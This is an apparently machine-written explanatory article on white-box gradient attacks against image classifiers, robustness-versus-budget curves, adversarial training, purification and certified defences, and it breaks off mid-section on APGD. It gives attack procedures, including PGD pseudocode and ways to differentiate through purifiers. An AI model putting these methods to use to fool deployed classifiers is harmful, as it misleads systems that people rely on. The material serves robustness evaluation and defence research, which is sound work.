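# White-box gradient attacks on image classifiers and the accuracy-versus-budget curves used to compare defences

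## Image classifiers, perturbation budgets and two kinds of defence

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two research groups independently found an effective way to make classifiers err in 2013. They used the classifier's gradients to work out which small changes to the input would be most likely to cause an error. The altered pictures, which often look unchanged to a person, are called adversarial examples. This kind of attack is called a white-box gradient attack if the attacker knows the whole system, including every weight.

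The perturbation budget ε caps how far the attacker may change an image. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack at a given budget. Researchers compare defences by repeating the attack at increasing budgets and plotting curves of robust accuracy against ε.

### Pixels, logits and the gradient that an attacker needs

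A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue, usually integers from 0 to 255. Listing these numbers in one row gives a vector x, which has 150,528 entries for an image of 224×224 pixels and 268,203 for one of 299×299. Many papers divide the numbers by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which is why budgets often appear as fractions like 8/255.

The network turns x into one score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

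$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(z_i)}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Most classifiers measure how wrong a prediction is with the cross-entropy loss $L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$, where y is the true class and θ is the weights. A probability of 0.9 on the true class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3.

Training differentiates this loss with respect to θ and shifts the weights so that the loss falls. An attack uses the same machinery the other way round. It holds θ fixed, differentiates with respect to x, and shifts the pixels so that the loss rises. The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each colour value, and a single backward pass through the network yields all of them. For a small change δ,

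$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta .$$

Small pixel changes can do harm together because that dot product adds up their effects. Suppose each of the gradient's 150,528 entries had a magnitude of only 0.0001 per pixel level. Changing one value by one level would barely affect the loss, but changing every value by one level, each in the direction that increases the loss, would raise it by about 15 if the approximation held that far.

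The gradient can also shrink towards zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target (1 for the true class, 0 for the others). If the network puts nearly all its probability on the right class, these differences are close to zero, and the gradient at the pixels may be too small to use even though a small change to the image would cause a misclassification.

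### What the attacker wants and may change

A claim that a classifier is robust means little unless it specifies the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this specification the threat model and define it by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either unfalsifiable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the whole image.

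*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two attack goals, writing C(x) for the label that the classifier assigns to an image x. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any label other than the correct label y, so that $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if $C(x^{adv}) = y^*$, where y* is a wrong label fixed in advance. Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted success, but the reverse does not hold. The difference matters on datasets with many similar classes. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) points out that an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another.

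The budget limits the attacker's capability by capping the size of the perturbation. If an attacker changes a grey image of three pixels from (100, 150, 200) to (103, 146, 200), the perturbation is δ = (3, −4, 0). Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, here 4. Its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2 + 0^2} = 5$. An ℓ∞ budget of 4 also allows (4, −4, 4), whose ℓ2 norm is about 6.9, while an ℓ2 budget of 5 also allows (5, 0, 0), which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ∞ budget permits a faint change to every pixel at once, whereas an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in one pixel.

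The gap between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sizes of a full-budget perturbation grows with the number of pixels. A perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7 on a 32×32 colour image, the size used in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The length is about 12 at 224×224 and 16 at 299×299. An ε given without its norm and image size therefore can't be compared across papers. *PurSAMERE* (2026), a study of a defence on CIFAR-10, runs separate tests with budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 1 in ℓ2. The size of ε also depends on the pixel scale. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) uses ε = 0.05, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is just under 13 pixel levels out of 255.

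A given ε also doesn't look the same on every kind of picture. In most of their experiments on photographs, Kurakin and colleagues changed pixel values by at most 16 levels, because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. On scanned ballot marks, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that perturbations become noticeable at that same size, 16/255.

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are a narrow model of what attackers do. They defend using them because a classifier that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too, although robustness to the small changes does not imply robustness to realistic ones.

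### What the attacker knows, and why the test assumes so much

NIST defines a white-box attacker as someone with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. The definition extends to adaptive attacks, which take account of any defence in place. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge. They may be able to query the system and read its answers, or they may build attacked images on a substitute network and hope that they also fool the target.

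Grey-box covers everything between white-box and black-box, so two grey-box results may involve very different attackers. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. In *PurSAMERE*, the grey-box attacker has the classifier, including its weights, but not the component that cleans images before classification.

Real attackers often use much cruder methods than the white-box model suggests. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. If attackers work this way, judging a defence against someone who can read every weight may seem excessive.

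Carlini and colleagues give several reasons for white-box testing. The oldest is Kerckhoffs' principle from nineteenth-century cryptography, under which a defence should stay secure even when its design is public, because designs leak. A system may keep a small secret, such as new random numbers for each image, if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. White-box testing also measures worst cases that random testing could miss. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but an attacker looking for it may find it directly.

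A system that is truly robust to white-box attackers is also robust to black-box ones, but the reverse doesn't follow. Measured robustness may not reflect true robustness, because some defences make the gradient useless without removing the small image changes that cause misclassification. This is called gradient masking, and it makes gradient attacks fail even though those changes still exist. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat it as strong evidence of masking when an attack without gradients outperforms one that uses them. They also see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. A grey-box test that hides the cleaning component from the attacker is close to such a test, so a good score on it is weak evidence of robustness.

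### VGG and Inception v3

Two old convolutional networks appear often in this work. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Both networks come from the contest based on ImageNet, a dataset with about 1.3 million training and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes.

In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) kept the rest of the design simple to isolate the effect of depth. Their networks are called VGG, after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group. VGG-16 and VGG-19 pass a 224×224 image through a single stack of convolutional layers with 3×3 filters. Three such layers in a row cover the same 7×7 area as one layer of 7×7 filters, but use 27C² weights instead of 49C², where C is the number of channels. Five pooling steps each halve the grid's width and height, and three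 fully connected layers produce the logits. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers and 138 million weights, and VGG-19 has 16 and 144 million.

Inception v3 is less plain. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, built it from modules that send the same input down several parallel branches, with different filters in each, and then join the outputs. They saved computation by splitting large filters into smaller ones, for example a 7×7 filter into a 1×7 followed by a 7×1. The network takes a 299×299 image and has 42 layers but fewer than 25 million weights. It also uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard mean and spread. In training, Szegedy and colleagues moved a tenth of each target label away from the true class and spread it evenly over all 1,000, which discourages extreme gaps between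 logits. (They write that tenth as ε too; it has nothing to do with the attacker's budget.)

The two designs differ in input size, depth, normalisation and training targets, so only further experiments could show whether the parallel branches or the plain stack caused any difference between their curves.

They became standard in large part because they were convenient. Simonyan and Zisserman released their two best models to the public, and Kurakin and colleagues say they assumed full knowledge of the network mainly so that they could use one pre-trained Inception v3 throughout, without having to train another good model. Public weights also let different groups attack the same network in principle, but models with the same name can have different weights, so their accuracy curves can start at different heights before any attack. The MMClassification toolbox offers VGG-16 with clean ImageNet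 accuracy of 71.62%, and a version with batch normalisation, which the original lacked, at 73.74%. For undefended Inception v3, Dong and colleagues measured 78.0%, while *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* reports 77.3%.

Neither network has been near the front of image recognition for years, but recent studies still use them. Some use one to represent convolutional networks alongside a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The September 2026 black-box study pairs Inception v3 with a transformer, and *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) pairs VGG-16 with one. VGG-16 also serves as a substitute for generating attacked images that are then tried on other classifiers, as in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026), where the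 final targets are classifiers with hand-designed features. Some applied work still considers these networks for practical tasks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* includes VGG-16 among its classifiers of ballot marks, and *A Feature-Level Ensemble Model for COVID-19 Identification in CXR Images* (2025) builds on Inception v3 to read chest X-rays. Results on the old networks are directly relevant to people who deploy such systems, but they are much weaker evidence about newer architectures.

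### Adversarial training and purification

Adversarial training tries to make the classifier itself resistant. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the attacked images with their correct labels. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no allowed change could fool the network. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. Training instead uses the best change the attack finds, so the guarantee depends on how close that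 change comes to the maximum. The guarantee also covers only the norm in the formula and budgets up to ε.

NIST lists the usual drawbacks of adversarial training as lower accuracy on clean images and high compute use, since every training step includes an attack. *NADD* (2026) adds that adversarially trained classifiers perform poorly against kinds of attack absent from training, and gives this as a reason to consider purification.

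Purification leaves the classifier f unchanged and puts a component P in front of it, so that the defended system computes f(P(x)). P is a denoiser or a generative model, today often a diffusion model, which has learned to remove noise from images in many small steps. P is meant to remove the attacker's changes while keeping the image's content. The main attraction, as *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) notes, is that the underlying classifier needs no retraining. The two kinds of defence can overlap, however, as *PurSAMERE* trains its classifier on purified images as well as original ones.

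For the attacker the two defences pose different problems. Adversarial training changes the values of the weights, and the route from loss to pixels stays what it was. Purification lengthens the route. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(P(x)), y\big) = J_P(x)^{\top} \, \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u = P(x)}$$

where $J_P$, the Jacobian of P, records how each output pixel of the purifier responds to each input pixel. An attacker who computes only the right-hand factor has the gradient of the classifier and not of the defended system. *TARO* (2026) is explicit that a correct white-box attack must optimise the whole composition. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) likewise defines its threat model as purifier followed by classifier.

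Computing gradients through the full purifier is laborious. A purifier with many steps contributes a Jacobian for each, and storing all the intermediate images can exhaust memory. If the steps are random, the attacker also has to average over repeated runs. One attack in *AMRM-Pure* takes 200 steps and averages 20 random runs at each, so it needs 4,000 gradient computations per image, each through the full purifier. Evaluators are therefore tempted to test purification with attacks that need less computation, which can make the defence look stronger than it is.

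### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof that no harmful change exists within ε of an image holds against every attack that stays within that budget, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs apply only to the specific images they cover, and that for many networks, even of modest size, they require too much computation to be practical.

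Experiments give an upper bound on true robust accuracy for the images tested, because a successful attack proves that a harmful change exists, while a failed one may only show that the attack was weak. How tight the bound is depends on the loss, the number of steps and the treatment of randomness. Descriptions of attack algorithms are therefore evidence about how to interpret a plotted accuracy, but not about whether any defence works. Experiments that change one thing at a time can also show what causes a difference between two curves.

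Benchmarks give up some of that control for breadth. Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 16 models under common rules, which makes their results comparable, unlike numbers from separate papers. A common set of attacks may still suit one defence badly, and that defence will then rank too high. Such errors are caught by case reports, in which researchers design an attack for a single published defence; NIST cites one team that got past 13 defences this way. A case report can refute a specific claim and explain the mistake behind it, but it cannot show how common such mistakes are in the field, since the investigators choose which defences to examine.

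## Theory: what the curve measures and what shape it must have

An accuracy-versus-budget curve rests on one number per image, the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. Researchers call it the minimum adversarial distance. For an image x with correct label y and pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

$$d(x, y) = \min \{ \|\delta\| : C(x + \delta) \neq y, \; x + \delta \in [0,1]^n \},$$

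where C(x) is again the classifier's label and n is the number of colour values. If the classifier already gets the unaltered image wrong, δ = 0 is enough and the distance is 0. The curve for N test images is the share of them whose distance exceeds the budget:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[ d(x_i, y_i) > \epsilon \right].$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) instead plotted the error rate, 1 − ρ(ε), to describe robustness without first picking a single budget. They also defined a margin curve, which counts an image as lost once its predicted label changes, whether or not the original label was correct. Every model's margin curve starts at zero losses, so the plot leaves out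 differences in clean accuracy.

### Start, slope and area

At ε = 0 the formula counts the images that the classifier gets right, so the curve starts at clean accuracy. It can never rise as ε grows, because an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make any change that a budget of 4/255 allows, and so can fool the classifier on every image that was vulnerable at the smaller budget.

The area under the curve also has a plain meaning. An image with distance d adds 1/N to the curve's height from 0 up to d and nothing after that, which makes its share of the area d/N. Adding up all the images gives

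$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} d(x_i, y_i),$$

the mean minimum distance. Carlini and colleagues list two common definitions of robustness, the worst-case loss at a fixed budget and the mean or median minimum distance. Both can be read off the same curve. If the loss is simply 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the worst-case loss is 1 − ρ(ε). The mean distance is the area, and the median is the budget at which the curve passes 50%.

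Suppose two models have the following minimum distances on ten images, in units of 1/255:

- Model A: 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 9, 12, 14, 16
- Model B: 0, 0, 0, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8

Counting the images above each budget gives the two curves.

| ε (in 1/255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

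A leads on clean images, B leads at ε = 4, and A leads again at ε = 8, where its accuracy is 40% and B's is zero. Area favours A, 6.3 to 4.7, but the median favours B, 6 to 4. If the plot stopped at ε = 8, A's area would fall to 4.4 while B's stayed at 4.7, so B would lead on area too. The rankings conflict because the two models are robust on different images and to different degrees, not because of a weak attack or measurement error. Summarising each curve as a single number necessarily loses some of that information.

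Two curves can cross any finite number of times. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, proved that for any two finite, non-overlapping sets of budgets, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that the first classifier does better at every budget in one set and the second does better at every budget in the other. Their construction uses points on a line, with a wide gap between the two classes. Both classifiers label every point correctly, but the first puts its threshold at the left end of the gap and the second at the right end. Within the budgets considered, attacks can make the first classifier mislabel only points from the left-hand class and the second only points from the right-hand class, so the distances from points to threshold can be chosen separately for each classifier. Benchmarks have also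 found crossings between the curves of real networks.

The slope also shows where the distances are concentrated. B's curve stays level up to ε = 5 and has collapsed by ε = 8 because all its positive distances lie between those values. Risse and colleagues saw a milder version of this in networks trained to withstand ε = 0.1 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, its clothing counterpart. The slope changed at about the training budget. They suspected that training had moved the decision boundary just past the budget used in the test, which gives high accuracy at that budget but little robustness to larger perturbations.

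### Why attacks give an upper bound

Nobody can compute d(x, y) exactly for a large network, so measured curves use the distance an attack finds. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Any change it finds that fools the classifier has size at least d(x, y), because d(x, y) is the minimum. Such a change can therefore overestimate d(x, y) but not underestimate it, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one at every budget.

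If an attack on model A returns 9 for the image whose true distance is 5 and finds every other distance correctly, the measured accuracy at ε = 8 is 50% instead of 40%. The measured accuracy at ε = 4 is still correct. The error raises the curve only at budgets between the true distance and the one the attack found, so a curve can be accurate over one range of budgets and far too high over another.

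Several attacks together do better than one. Scionis and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack in a pool finds for each image and call this estimate the attack frontier. Adding an attack to the pool can lower this curve but can't raise it. Replacing one attack with another can raise it, because an attack that is stronger on average may still do worse on some images.

Fixed-budget attacks, which maximise the loss within a given ε, also give upper bounds, since only their successes prove anything about d(x, y). If the evaluator runs the attack from scratch at each budget, the measured curve may rise in places, although the true curve cannot. Such a rise is a standard warning sign of a failed attack.

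Measured curves give only upper bounds on robust accuracy, so comparing two of them doesn't establish which defence is more robust. We can be sure that one defence is more robust at a given budget only if a lower bound on its accuracy exceeds the upper bound on the other's.

### Certificates and the lower bound

Lower bounds come from proofs of robustness, called certificates. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) divides certification methods into exact and conservative ones. An exact method determines whether a harmful change exists within a given radius of an image, so it would give the true curve. A conservative method either certifies the image or declines to, and it may decline even when no such change exists. At the time, no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, while the first layer of VGG-16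 alone produces about 3.2 million.

Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by certifying a different classifier. Randomised smoothing takes any base classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often when the image receives random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent label under this noise, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other label. Then g keeps its label for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

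$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2} \left( \Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B) \right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If only $p_A$ is known, setting $p_B = 1 - p_A$ gives $R = \sigma \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With σ = 0.5, a label that appears 90% of the time has a radius of about 0.64, and one that appears 99% of the time has a radius of about 1.16.

The proof works by finding the worst possible f. Shifting the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all the base classifiers that return the top label with probability $p_A$ on the original cloud, the one whose probability for that label falls the most is a linear classifier with a boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability drops to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which is above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The actual f returns the top label with at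 least this probability, so the smoothed prediction does not change within that radius. The proof requires no assumptions about the internals of f, so it works for large networks.

In practice, $p_A$ must be estimated by sampling. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each image through a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. This took 110 seconds per image and left at most a 0.1% chance that a certified radius was wrong. They certified 49% of 500 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows changes of 25 levels in each of 100 pixels, or 8 levels in each of 1,000.

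Cohen and colleagues chose the best σ for each radius, so those four numbers don't form the curve of a single model. The model that gives the 49% has a clean accuracy of 67%, and the one that gives the 12% has 44%. More noise allows certification at larger radii but lowers accuracy at smaller ones. With only 500 images, each figure has a standard error of up to about two percentage points.

Sampling also caps the certified radius at about 3.8σ, because the confidence bound on $p_A$ stays slightly below 1 even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. For σ = 0.25, the certified curve must therefore reach zero before ε = 0.96, however robust the smoothed classifier is.

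Cohen and colleagues also ran DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, on an undefended network of the same architecture and plotted the result beside the certified curves. A certified curve is a lower bound on the defended network's robust accuracy, while the attack curve is an upper bound on the undefended network's. Wherever the certified curve is higher, the defended network is therefore more robust on the tested images, apart from the small chance of a false certificate. Attack results for two defences can never guarantee a ranking in this way, because both curves are upper bounds.

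The certificate is much less useful for ℓ∞ curves. On a 224×224 colour image, an ℓ∞ change of size ε can have an ℓ2 length of up to 388ε. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers ℓ∞ budgets only up to about 0.33/255, and a radius of 3.0 covers them up to about 2/255. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it gives no lower bound for the unsmoothed network.

### Why accuracy can fall at a tiny budget

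Nothing so far explains why a curve should drop steeply near its left-hand end. The best-known explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and starts with a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a score w·x + b. A change δ moves the score by w·δ. If no entry of δ may be larger than ε, the attacker's best choice is to change every input by the full ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The score then moves by

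$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} |w \cdot \delta| = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1 .$$

With VGG's 150,528 inputs and weights of magnitude 0.001, $\|w\|_1$ is about 150.5, so a budget of 8/255 can change the score by at most about 4.7. If the attacker instead chose the signs at random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the change would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.012. The worst change is about 388 times this standard deviation, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of inputs. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise at a budget where a gradient attack defeats it completely.

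A control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues fits this account. They attacked MNIST classifiers at ε = 0.25 with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. A network trained on digits with random ±ε noise still misclassified 86.2%, whereas one trained on FGSM examples misclassified 17.9%. Random noise almost never points in the damaging direction, so training on it teaches the network little about that direction.

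To change the label, the attacker has to move the score to zero. The minimum ℓ∞ distance of a correctly classified image is then

$$d_\infty(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_1},$$

as Göpfert and colleagues also derive. With the weights above, an image with a score of 1 has a distance of about 1.7/255, and one with a score of 5 has a distance of about 8.5/255. The curve of a linear classifier is just the distribution of its scores, divided by $\|w\|_1$.

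Having many inputs doesn't by itself make a linear classifier fragile, because w·x also sums over all of them. Suppose uniform mid-grey has a score of zero, and every value in some image differs from mid-grey by 0.1 in the direction of its weight. The score is then about 15, and the distance to the decision boundary is 0.1, or about 25/255. Accuracy falls at small budgets when the scores of real images are small compared with $\|w\|_1$, which happens if most of the contributions to w·x cancel.

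For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient sign gives the worst change exactly, so this is one of the few cases in which an attack gives points on the true curve rather than an upper bound. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell threes from sevens, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% at ε = 0.25.

### What the choice of norm does to the shape

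For a linear classifier, changing the norm changes only the denominator of the distance. The denominator is $\|w\|_2$ for ℓ2 distances and the largest absolute weight for ℓ1 distances, which add up the absolute changes. All the distances change by the same factor, and Göpfert and colleagues conclude that changing the norm only stretches or squeezes the curve along the ε axis. Risse and colleagues point out that this factor differs between classifiers, so the curves of two linear classifiers can cross in one norm and not in another.

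The rule does not hold for a curved boundary. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from the parabolic boundary $x_2 = x_1^2$. The ℓ2 error curve therefore jumps from zero to one at a budget of 1. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves rise in steps because the points' distances from the boundary vary in those norms.

For every classifier, ℓ∞ robust accuracy is never higher than ℓ2 robust accuracy at the same numerical ε. This is because the ℓ∞ norm of a change is never larger than its ℓ2 norm, so the ℓ∞ attacker can make every change the ℓ2 attacker can. Göpfert and colleagues infer that showing robustness in ℓ∞ is sufficient for the other norms. That is correct, but the guarantee is weak for images. Robustness to 8/255 in ℓ∞ implies robustness to 0.031 in ℓ2, a tiny fraction of the ℓ2 budgets that evaluators use.

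### Where the linear picture fails for deep networks

Near a given image, the gradient of the gap between two logits takes the place of w. Many networks are built from piecewise linear units, so the whole network is exactly linear within some region around the image, and its slope changes at the region's border. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the logits of one MNIST digit along the FGSM direction and found that they were conspicuously piecewise linear in ε and that wrong labels held over a wide range of ε.

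*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its strict form, in which the network is linear over the distance an attack covers. The clean image and its FGSM version would then lie in the same linear region. They lay in different ones, and the network was significantly more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's fundamental assumption. The result does rule out a single slope between the two images, but many small effects can still add up along one direction if the slope changes without reversing, so the core of the argument holds in a weaker form.

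The failure gets worse at larger budgets. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites FGSM error rates on ImageNet of around 63–69% for ε from 2 to 32 pixel levels. If the slope at the original image stayed constant, 16 times the budget would move the scores 16 times as far, and the error rate should climb towards 100%. It barely changes, which suggests that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide that far away. A curve measured with a single gradient step is therefore likely to be a loose upper bound on accuracy under attack at large budgets.

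The linear argument also doesn't show that robust classifiers are impossible. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a linear model cannot be constant near each training point while giving different points different outputs, whereas a network with enough hidden units can. Training may not find such a function, however, and the ordinary training objective doesn't require one.

### The right-hand end of the curve

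The pixel scale limits accuracy at large budgets. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can move every colour value of every image to 0.5, which turns all the test images into the same uniform grey picture. Carlini and colleagues use this to show that no classifier can beat random guessing at that budget. A deterministic classifier gives the grey picture one label, so it misclassifies every image with a different correct label. Hence ρ(0.5) can't exceed the share of the most common class, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, with its ten equal classes, and 0.1% on ImageNet.

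Randomness in a defence doesn't help, because a classifier that picks its label for the grey picture at random still has an expected accuracy of 1/K over K equally common classes.

In ℓ2, this reference point is at a much larger budget, because turning an image grey can take a change of up to $0.5\sqrt{n}$, or about 28 for CIFAR-10 and 194 for a 224×224 image.

### When a budget can change the true label

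The definition of d(x, y) assumes that y is still the correct label after the change. This is false at ε = 0.5, where an attack can turn any image into a uniform grey square that belongs to none of the classes. From some smaller ε onward, the curve therefore counts images that have lost their content as well as the classifier's mistakes.

One way to find the place is to check when people stop recognising the images. Carlini and colleagues report that people can often still read MNIST digits with ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. That 0.2 is 51/255, more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

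Risse and colleagues searched datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels. The smallest ℓ∞ distance was 0.88 on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a set of German traffic signs. They argue that once the attack budget reaches about this distance, any classifier must trade accuracy against robustness, because an attacker can turn an image of one class into an image of another. The conflict begins at half that distance, because the average of the two images is equally far from both, and any label the classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. That puts the first forced error at about 34/255 on CIFAR-10 and 9/255 on the traffic signs. A budget of 8/255 is well below the limit on CIFAR-10 but just below it on the signs.

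These limits come from the single closest pair, so they give little indication of how many images a classifier must get wrong. They can also be too high, because an image can lose its label without turning into a different picture. CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable at 0.2, but none can turn into a test image from another class until 0.27.

How much an image can be changed before its content is lost also depends on its contrast. A budget of 8/255 can flatten an underexposed photograph whose pixel values all lie between 10 and 26 to a uniform 18, but the same object in a sunlit picture would still be easy to recognise. Göpfert and colleagues note that no norm can match human perception on every image. For most CIFAR-10 photographs, 8/255 is small enough that a wrong label is the classifier's error, but the largest ε for which this is true varies from image to image.

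## Procedure: computing the attacks and sweeping the budget

Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks can both overestimate an image's distance d(x, y) but never underestimate it, so the goal is to keep the overestimate small at every budget on the plot. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the formulas below.

### FGSM, BIM and PGD

The single step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

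Suppose three colour values of 100, 150 and 253 (on the 0–255 scale) have gradients of 0.3, −0.001 and 0.2. With a budget of 8 levels, FGSM moves them to 108, 142 and 261, and clipping to the valid range brings the last one back to 255. The second value moves as far as the first, although its gradient is 300 times smaller, because an ℓ∞ budget allows every value to move by the full ε at once. The ℓ2 version adds $\epsilon \nabla_x L / \|\nabla_x L\|_2$, so each value moves in proportion to its gradient.

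Carlini and colleagues warn against using FGSM as the only attack in an evaluation. Its inventors meant it to show how linearly networks behave, and many defences stop it almost completely without stopping other attacks.

The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big( x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)) \big).$$

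Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that brings the image back inside the budget. In ℓ∞, the projection clips each value to within ε of its original. In ℓ2, it multiplies the change δ by $\epsilon / \|\delta\|_2$ if δ is longer than ε. A final clip keeps every value between 0 and 1. This clip can only move values closer to the originals, so the image stays within the budget.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training, is BIM with a random start. It first adds a random number between −ε and ε to every colour value. The gradient at the original image may be useless, and a random offset gives the attack a chance to start somewhere better. In pseudocode, with C(x) again the classifier's label:

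```
PGD(x, y, ε, α, T):
    δ ← random values between −ε and ε
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    repeat T times:
        if C(x + δ) ≠ y: return δ
        g ← gradient of the loss at x + δ
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε)
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    return δ
```

The line that computes g has to differentiate through the whole defended system. If a step has no useful gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation (BPDA), and if the system is random, the attacker can average the gradient over its random choices (EOT). Neither change affects the rest of the loop.

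Carlini and colleagues consider BIM and PGD nearly identical apart from the random start, so reporting both adds little evidence.

### APGD and the DLR loss

No single step size α for PGD suits every model. If α is too large, the attack repeatedly overshoots the maximum of the loss, and if it is too small, the attack may not reach it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) list badly tuned attack settings among the frequent causes of inflated robustness estimates and propose Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size as it runs.

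Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, write its update as

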